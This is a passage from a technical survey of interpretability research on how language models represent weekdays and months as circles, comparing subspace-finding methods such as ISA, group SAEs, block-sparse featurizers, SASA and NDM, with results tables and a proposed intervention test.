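*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that models calculate on these circles. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 92% of weekday questions and 82% of month questions correctly when the interval is at most one full cycle. To find the month six months after August, the model appears to add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

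Feucht and colleagues found the circle for the starting day or month throughout the layers at the word that names it. At the last position in the prompt, where the answer appears, they found no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined its inputs at layer 18. They showed this by training small subspaces so that swapping their contents between prompts changed the answer predictably. Swapping the starting month worked almost every time just before layer 18's final computation. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the result worked instead.

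They then moved the result between different kinds of prompt. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time. Inserting the result for six months after August into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. If both kinds of answer count, over 60% of these transfers worked, and none produced a month.

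The layer does use circles for this addition, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. On the period-10 circle, 4 and 14 have the same position. The addition depends mostly on 28 of the layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) extended the month questions to sums as high as 96. Llama 3.1 8B answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of questions overall. Extra training on the task sharpened the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 but not those with other periods.

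This weakens the stronger claim by Engels and colleagues that the circle is the basic unit of the computation. It doesn't contradict their intervention results, because the model still has to read the starting month before it can add. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B might calculate differently.

The base-ten circles also show how ISA could put too much in one block. The position on the period-10 circle determines the position on the period-5 circle, so the two planes belong to one block under ISA's definition. But different groups of neurons write to the two planes. On addition prompts with equally frequent last digits, the energy correlations between the planes are zero, so a pairwise grouping step would keep them separate. In ordinary text, both planes would usually be inactive and would switch on together. If each is exactly zero when inactive,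 the energy correlation between coordinates from different planes is close to 2/3, twice the correlation between coordinates of the same plane.

### Steering around the circle

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the shape of the circle instead of swapping days. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activation vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities. For weekdays, distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they used straight-line distances between activations.

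They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along a straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbors. To measure how unnatural the outputs became, they added up the distance from the curve of normal outputs:

| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
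| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |

They also worked backward, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the resulting paths resembled the activation curve (R² of 0.77) more than a straight line (0.42).

This is evidence about which path to follow within a subspace, not about which subspace ISA should choose. The curve and the straight lines both stay within the space spanned by the average activations for the seven days. That space has at most six dimensions, and ISA could at best supply it. Wurgaft and colleagues also used the known order of the days to fit the curve, and they changed activations in a late layer, which is already close to the output.

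Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the layer makes a large difference. When they steered around the weekday circle at layer 2 of the same model, the later activations and output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Sensitivity to small changes was lowest along seven spokes, one per day, that extended beyond the circle. They found similar patterns in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for weekday names, but some of it remained after they excluded those names.

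They also examined whether positions between neighboring days have meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation toward Sunday and "very late" moves it toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts with clock times, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the plane, along the direction from early to late, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

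A large enough sample would show some dependence between the time of day and the position on the circle, even though the model doesn't seem to use that position to determine the time. The gaps don't hinder ISA, because seven evenly spaced points have the same kurtosis and energy correlation as a full circle.

A more serious difficulty for ISA comes from Gupta and colleagues' experiment on ordinary web text. In the weekday plane, activations for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius.

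We can estimate what this would do to the usual ISA statistics. Suppose that 1% of inputs mention a weekday and that the same amount of Gaussian scatter is present on every input:

| Scatter, as a share of the circle's radius | Excess kurtosis | Energy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147 | 0.33 |
| 0.23 | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At 0.65, these statistics barely detect the circle because nearly all the variance in the plane comes from other things. ICA might do better than a simple projection onto the plane, because its components can use other directions to cancel the effect of the preceding text. Researchers would have to measure whether the components can cancel enough of it.

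### A test for a weekday block

Showing that a model uses coordinates together requires an intervention, because statistical dependence can only show that they belong together in the data. If ISA returned a weekday block from Mistral 7B, a researcher could use the following intervention to test whether the model uses the block.

1. **Find the block without weekday labels.** Run ISA on ordinary text at layer 8, then use labeled examples to choose the block that best separates the days. Check the order of the days on fresh text. Seven randomly placed days are in calendar order, in either direction, with probability 1/360. Mistral's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so among 2,048 random planes we would expect five or six to pass this check by luck.
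2. **Swap the whole block.** Replace x with x + A_m(y′ − y), where A_m holds the block's columns of the mixing matrix, y its current coordinates and y′ its average coordinates for another day. The other blocks stay as they are. The model's answer should change to the one that the new day requires. If it doesn't, repeat the swap with the other blocks set to their averages, in case they contain a second copy of the original day.
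3. **Swap one coordinate.** If Monday lies at 0 degrees on an even circle, Monday's first coordinate and Wednesday's second give a point at 44 degrees, which is closest to Tuesday. The answer to "Two days from Monday is" should then become Thursday, which is wrong for both Monday and Wednesday. The prediction for a real block should use the measured positions of the days.
4. **Compare with other subspaces.** Make changes of the same length in other ISA blocks and in pairs of components from different blocks. The weekday block should have a much larger effect than these. It should also come close to the SAE plane and the fitted probe when all three use the same prompts and the same treatment of the remaining dimensions.
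5. **Check for side effects.** Changing the day should leave unrelated predictions alone, such as the hour at which a train leaves.

The third step is the most specific to a two-dimensional feature. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues propose a different criterion, which calls a subspace reducible if running the model on two perpendicular parts separately and adding the outputs gives the same result as running it on both together. This criterion would count some circles as reducible even though the model uses them as a whole. For example, if a model scores each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction, each score is a sum of one term per coordinate, but neither coordinate alone identifies the day.

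The researcher should use only prompts that the unaltered model answers correctly, and fix the required success rate before looking at the results. The prompts should also include tasks other than addition. If a block passed on all the tasks, that would show that the model reads the day from it, even if it does the arithmetic elsewhere. A block that separated the days on new text but failed the swaps would still be a real pattern in the activations, but there would be no evidence that the model uses it for these tasks.

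## Subspaces found by sparsity and other criteria

The weekday planes that researchers altered in language models came from clusters of SAE directions or from probes fitted to labeled prompts, not from ISA. Several groups have since tried to learn whole subspaces directly, mostly by looking for ones that are rarely active. Rarity and independence are different criteria, though they often pick out the same planes.

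### Why single directions split a circle

A standard SAE minimises, on average over activation vectors x,

½‖x − Da‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |a_m|),

where the columns of D are the learned directions, each of length 1, and a holds their activations. A direction together with its activation is called a latent. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons why such an SAE splits a multi-dimensional feature across many latents.

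One is a matter of counting. Suppose that a feature needs d_i dimensions, that its points fill at least a patch of a sphere of radius t, and that the SAE may use only k directions at a time, with k below d_i. To bring every point within a distance ε, the number of directions must be at least

C (t/ε)^((d_i − k)/k),

where C does not depend on ε. For a full circle and k = 1, a direct calculation gives 16 lines for an error of 10% of the radius, or 32 latents if activations can't be negative. With k = 2, two lines are enough for any error. The bound applies to continuous features. Seven isolated weekdays don't fill a patch, and seven directions reconstruct them exactly, one at a time.

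The other reason is that extra directions can reduce the penalty. With directions at 0 and 90 degrees, a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 needs two activations of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. A third direction at 45 degrees would need a single activation of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for small enough λ, adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the best attainable loss, even though the basis directions could already reconstruct everything. The gain soon shrinks: if non-negative latents are evenly spaced around a circle, exact reconstruction needs an average total activation of 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with sixteen. The proof assumes the best possible activations for every input and doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents instead of penalising their sum.

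### Group SAEs and their negative results

One remedy is to divide the latents into groups and penalise the length of each group's activation vector, which is √(a₁² + a₂²) for a group of two. If two perpendicular directions in one group represent a circle, the penalty is then the same at every angle, and adding more directions does not reduce it.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer's version of ISA for image patches minimises the same sum of lengths. Their method requires all directions to be perpendicular after whitening, so it can have at most as many coordinates as there are dimensions. A group SAE replaces this requirement with one that its groups reconstruct the data. It is therefore close to an ISA with a fixed block size, except that it can have more blocks than could all be perpendicular to each other.

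The first attempts on language models went badly. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, one of the researchers who found the weekday circles describes three months of work with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. They began with synthetic data made of 1,600 ellipses in random planes of a 200-dimensional space, each active independently on 1% of inputs. Ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents found the planes but recovered only about half of the variance. The larger SAE learned about twice as many directions per plane as the smaller one, as the penalty argument would predict.

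Group SAEs with two latents per group put both of a group's directions in the same plane, but the directions were copies of each other. Splitting an activation equally between two copies reduces the length of the group's activation vector by a factor of √2, so the penalty on that length encourages copies. An extra penalty on directions that point the same way made them perpendicular. Several groups still ended up in each plane, and the team never solved this. One likely cause is that activations could not be negative. Two perpendicular directions with non-negative activations cover only a quarter of a plane, so a single pair cannot represent a full circle.

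On layer 7 of GPT-2, the group SAE reconstructed slightly more variance than an ordinary SAE with the same sparsity, and the latents in a group often fired together. But the planes showed little interesting structure. Of the 25 latents that responded most to months, about half shared a group with another of the 25, and many fired on several neighboring months instead of one. Representing the circle of months still took many latents, and the circle was just as clear in the ordinary SAE's reconstruction.

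Learning which latents belong together also proved difficult. When the researchers shuffled the vectors of an SAE trained on synthetic data, further training did not restore the correct groups. The penalty is lower if two related latents share a group, but nothing in training moves a latent toward a group it is not already in. Two-step ISA avoids this problem because it chooses the groups only after ICA has found the directions.

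Another question in the post is how to tell a multi-dimensional feature from one-dimensional features that merely occur together. ISA has the same difficulty, since its definition puts either case in a single block.

### Block-Sparse Featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, had more success with the same principle. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They call their methods Block-Sparse Featurizers (BSFs) and derive them from a model of how activation vectors arise:

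x = sum of z_g D_g over the active blocks g, plus Gaussian noise.

The rows of D_g are perpendicular axes of length 1 that span the subspace of block g, and z_g holds its b coordinates. Each block is active with probability π, independently of the others, and its coordinates are then uniformly distributed in a ball of volume V. If the directions are known and the noise has variance σ², the most probable coordinates minimise

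½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π).

The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, not on where a point lies inside a block. The derivation assumes independent blocks, as ISA does, but it also requires them to be rarely active. As π approaches 1, λ becomes negative and the penalty no longer favors few active blocks.

An exact search over combinations of blocks would take too long, so BSFs compute all coordinates in one linear step and then select blocks by length. The vanilla version keeps the k longest. The Grassmannian version does the same but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The group-lasso version shortens every block by a learned amount and drops those that reach zero. In all three, coordinates can be negative and blocks can overlap.

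To test them, Fel and colleagues placed 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, doughnuts and other curved shapes. Together they need about 237 coordinates, so ISA could not have separated them all. Each data point was the sum of four features. The score was the share of a feature's variance that a single matching block reconstructed:

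| Method | Average share reconstructed |
|---|---|
| Best possible, with the true subspaces known | 0.99 |
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

SMixAE is another method with multi-dimensional units. Allowing negative coordinates and selecting blocks separately for each input raised its score to 0.85, which fits the explanation above of why the group SAEs failed. The mixture of factor analyzers scores poorly because it assigns each data point to one subspace, although each point here is a sum over four subspaces. Modeling each point as a sum over the learned subspaces instead raised the score to 0.88.

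These data suit BSFs well because they have no noise, all the features are equally large, and the active features are chosen at random. Real activations may not have these properties, so Fel and colleagues used another measure for DINOv3, a vision model with 768-dimensional activation vectors. They estimated how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy, including the bits for the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

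Blocks save bits mainly by shortening the list of what is active. If each block has four directions, naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while naming the same 64 directions individually out of 16,384 would take about 600. Larger blocks need more bits for coordinates, so there is a best block size. With 20% of the variance left unexplained, which hardly affected DINOv3's accuracy at classifying images, the best size was two to four dimensions for the Grassmannian version and one to three for the vanilla version, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

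They also conclude that visual concepts are typically two- to four-dimensional. When a block could use 16 dimensions, its average stable rank, which compares the total variation with that along the axis with the most variation, was about three. This number depends heavily on the measure. The effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight, works out at about ten in their results for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. They did not test whether the blocks were irreducible, so a wide block could hold several one-dimensional features that often occur together.

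The best-understood example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which separate neurons detect curves at different angles. One BSF block responded to curves at every angle. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, 59% of the block's variance followed a single cycle, 18% a double cycle and 12% a triple cycle. Noise of matched strength put only 0.04% in each of the higher cycles. As with the base-ten circles in Llama, the planes of these cycles belong to one block under ISA's definition, but pairwise grouping would separate them if the data contained only pictures of curves.

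In DINOv3, two blocks tracked sunlight and shadow across twelve computer-generated objects. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block changed the shape of a pretzel or a hat. Fel and colleagues have not shown that BSFs work on language models, and they suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language would not match how these models represent things.

### Subspace-Aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi did train a block method on language models. Their Subspace-Aware SAE (SASA) also keeps the longest groups, but it adds a penalty on the dimensions inside each group:

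average ‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ_g ‖D_g E_g‖_*.

Here E_g computes the coordinates of group g, D_g maps them back to part of the activation vector, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. This penalty shrinks the dimensions that a group doesn't need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, if the penalty is small enough, every optimal solution uses one group that spans exactly the feature's subspace. If two groups divided the sphere between them, each would still need all the dimensions, so the SASA objective would count them twice. The theorem doesn't cover several features active at once.

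In GPT-2 Small, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions with three recent kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions:

| Measure | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
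| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the latents that normally represent a feature, such as "starts with S", are weak or inactive on some words and other latents represent it there instead. SASA had much less absorption, but its reconstructions lost over four times as much prediction quality as the best SAE's, and its groups were harder to describe. The fourth comparison may favor SASA because it compared one group with up to six SAE latents chosen for how well they detect the whole family, such as weekdays. That criterion can miss a latent that fires only for Tuesday, which detects weekdays poorly but helps tell them apart.

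The results depend on group size. With two directions per group instead of six, mean absorption for the families rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE. A weekday circle needs only two dimensions, so much of the benefit of larger groups probably comes from keeping other related directions together. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, in separate regions of its six-dimensional space. The penalty also does not reliably recover the number of dimensions in a feature. On synthetic data, groups that represented a one-dimensional feature should have had an effective rank near 1, but the average was 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it.

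In Mistral 7B, one group held all twelve months in order around a ring. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the group's subspace from the activation vector, the model's probability of naming a month next fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding the group's typical vector at double strength raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors raised it to at most 8.3%. These results show that the subspace influences whether the model names a month, but not that the position on the ring determines which month it names.

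Dalili and Mahdavi also suggest that learning a subspace may take less data than learning many split directions. Their bounds don't show whether this is true for circles. For an error of 10% of the radius in 768 dimensions, with 95% confidence, about 530,000 samples are enough to estimate the plane, and at least 86 are needed to see all 16 split directions. Learning the plane could therefore take more or less data than learning the split directions.

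### Nearest neighbors inside a subspace

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, by Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn, introduces neighbor distance minimization (NDM), the closest of these methods to ISA. NDM rotates the activation vectors, splits the rotated coordinates into subspaces, and searches for the rotation that minimizes the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbor within each subspace.

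An example with two features, each with ten possible values, shows why this works. If each subspace holds one feature, its points fall in ten places, and every point has close neighbors. If the subspaces mix the features, the points spread over up to a hundred places, and the neighbors are further away. Nearest-neighbor distances are also a standard way to estimate entropy, so NDM resembles ISA, which minimizes the sum of the block entropies.

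The resemblance is only loose. The entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, multiplied by the number of dimensions, while NDM uses the plain distance because the logarithm didn't help in early experiments. NDM also skips whitening, so its subspaces must be perpendicular in the original activation space. In the earlier two-source example, whitening and ICA can separate the sources, but a rotation alone can't, because the columns of the mixing matrix are only 27 degrees apart.

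NDM determines block sizes by starting with small subspaces of equal size and merging them. It repeatedly estimates the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, and merges a pair if this value, divided by the pair's total number of dimensions, exceeds a threshold. In language models, Huang and Hahn started with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so NDM could not have isolated a weekday plane.

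The first test of NDM used a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features form two independent groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group is active at a time. NDM found the two six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly. With 400 features in four groups, the result was close but not exact.

For GPT-2 Small, they used information that earlier studies had located in the network, such as the previous word or the starting year in a sentence about a span of years. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different prompt and measured the effect on the answer. If one subspace holds the information, replacing its contents should produce most of the total effect. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single one has all of it.

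NDM scored 0.71 on average across five tests and across versions of the effect with and without corrections for a subspace's size and variance. Clusters of SAE directions scored 0.56, the better of two versions of principal component analysis scored 0.38, and random subspaces scored 0.21. Without the corrections, NDM's lead over the SAE clusters nearly disappears (0.69 to 0.68), and the clusters do better on two of the five tests. The comparison may also favor NDM because Huang and Hahn report results from its best settings, and the clusters had to use the subspace sizes found by NDM.

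Inspection was also encouraging, with separate subspaces in one layer holding the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B with prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training, for example by stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Qwen repeated the false statement about 60% of the time. When they replaced one 256-dimensional subspace with its contents from a prompt about an invented person, Qwen always repeated it. Replacing the same subspace with contents from a prompt that disrupted only the false statement made no difference. A different subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the false statement. Nobody has worked out in detail what determines whether these models give the learned answer or the one in the prompt, so this is weaker evidence than the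 GPT-2 tests.

### Regrouping the directions of a finished SAE

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions by the angles between them. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes grouping by when the latents fire. In experiments with known shapes, SAEs represented a curved feature in one of three ways:

- **Shattering:** every small part of the shape has its own latent.
- **Compact capture:** a few latents act as coordinates for the whole shape.
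- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping regions.

SAEs trained on real networks showed dilution. Across a range of temperatures, one latent responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. The researchers therefore recorded which latents fired on which inputs, clustered the latents by the statistical dependence between their firing patterns, and examined the space each cluster spans.

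Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, mention that this regrouping used an Ising model. Such a model assigns a pattern of firing latents a probability proportional to

exp(Σ_i h_i f_i + Σ_(i<j) J_ij f_i f_j),

where f_i is 1 if latent i fires and 0 if not. The number h_i controls how often a latent fires, and J_ij how strongly two latents are linked once the others are taken into account. If A and C fire together only because both tend to accompany B, they are correlated, but J between A and C is zero. An energy correlation would not make this distinction.

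Firing patterns work best for dilution, where neighboring latents overlap and a chain of them can connect the whole shape. They are of little use for shattering. If each weekday has its own latent and 1% of inputs mention a weekday, two of these latents never fire together, but their firing patterns have a correlation of only −0.001. The angles between the latents' directions may then be more informative. Goodfire shows several shapes found this way in Llama 3.1 8B but gives no success rate.

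### Subspaces that matter for an output

All the methods so far look only at activation vectors, and a subspace can have a striking structure without affecting the model's answer. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), by Chormai and colleagues, builds the effect into the search. It starts from an attribution method, which divides the network's score for a chosen output among the coordinates of an activation vector. If coordinate i receives the share x_i c_i, a subspace with perpendicular axes U_k receives

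R_k = (U_kᵀx) · (U_kᵀc).

DRSA looks for perpendicular subspaces that each receive a large share on some inputs. It pools over inputs, giving more weight to the largest shares, and then over subspaces, giving more weight to the smallest, so that no subspace goes unused. If c equaled x, R_k would be the pooled energy from Hyvärinen and Hoyer's ISA, and the search would favor subspaces whose energy is usually low and occasionally very high.

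DRSA was designed to explain image classifiers, for example by separating the visual patterns that support one class. Its subspaces depend on the chosen output and attribution method. They could help identify which blocks to intervene on, but they can't replace the intervention.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Criterion | More features than dimensions? | Block size | Orthogonal blocks? | Cost | Tested on |
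|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | Independent blocks | No | Fixed, or found by clustering | Only after whitening | One ICA fit per layer and a table of all pairs | Synthetic data, image patches; only separate steps on language models |
| Group SAEs | Reconstruction with short groups | Yes | Fixed | No | Similar to an SAE | Synthetic circles, GPT-2 |
| BSFs | Reconstruction from few active blocks | Yes | Fixed maximum | No | Similar to an SAE, repeated to compare block sizes | Toy shapes, DINOv3, InceptionV1, SDXL |
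| SASA | Few active groups with few dimensions | Yes | Fixed maximum, reduced by a penalty | No | 300 to 500 million tokens | GPT-2, Mistral 7B |
| NDM | Near neighbors in each subspace | Only inside a subspace | Merging by mutual information | Yes | Repeated neighbor searches and dependence estimates | Toy networks, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B |
| Regrouping | Dependent firing of SAE latents | Yes | Found by clustering | No | A trained SAE and an Ising model | Llama 3.1 8B |
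| DRSA | Relevance to an output | No | Fixed | Yes | Attributions for every input | Image classifiers |

### When sparsity and independence agree

If two circular features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, ISA finds both planes through their energy correlations. Projections onto the correct planes also have a smaller average total length than projections onto blocks that take one coordinate from each circle. Both criteria therefore pick the same planes, as long as all the features fit into the available dimensions. When they don't fit, only the sparse methods can still return every plane.

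If both circles are active on every input, ISA still finds the planes because the energy correlation inside each is −1. The group penalty ranks the planes last because their blocks each have length √2 on every input, for a total of 2.83, while blocks with one coordinate from each circle have an average total of only 2.71. A BSF that keeps two blocks would not favor the planes, since any division of the four dimensions reconstructs the data perfectly. This case matters in practice because a word always has a position in the text and a preceding word, and NDM found subspaces for both. The belief planes in the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained are also always active.

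The result reverses when the circles are never active together. If each input activates exactly one of two circles, and both are active equally often, the correct planes have a total length of 2, whereas blocks that mix the circles evenly can have a total of 2.83. Sparsity therefore separates the circles, while independence puts all four coordinates in one block. NDM is also meant to group them, because Huang and Hahn regard features that exclude each other as values of one variable. One large subspace may be more useful for tracing how a network handles "the current word", but separate features are better for finding out which word it is.

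Sparsity also doesn't penalize blocks for being too large. Suppose two independent line features, each of strength 1, are active on a share p of inputs. In separate blocks, their average total length is 2p. In a shared block, inputs on which both are active contribute √2 instead of 2, which lowers the average by about 0.59p². This reduction is tiny for rare features, but it always favors merging. Counting active blocks has the same bias. Sparse methods therefore need a limit on block size, whereas ISA would separate the two lines.

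The two criteria could therefore work in sequence. A BSF or SASA could first find small subspaces, even when there are more features than dimensions, and ICA within each subspace could then test whether it splits into independent parts. Running ICA on six or sixteen dimensions would take little compute. However, selecting only the inputs on which a block is active can itself create dependence, which the test would have to take into account.

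### Comparisons still to be run

Researchers have compared ICA with ordinary SAEs only for single directions, in the early baselines and in *ICA Lens*. Fel and colleagues cite ISA as a forerunner of their blocks but do not run it. SASA is compared mainly with other SAEs, and NDM mainly with principal components, random subspaces and clustered SAE directions. None of these comparisons includes ICA followed by grouping. The papers also do not compare BSFs, SASA and NDM with one another.

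A good first test would use the toy data for BSFs and gradually raise the number of features from below the number of dimensions to well above it. ISA should do well at first, and the point at which it fails would show how much superposition it can tolerate. Varying how often the features are active would test the sparse methods, which should fail as the features approach constant activity. On GPT-2, researchers could group the published ICA components and measure how well each block identifies the weekday or month, using the same test and the same number of coordinates as for SASA.
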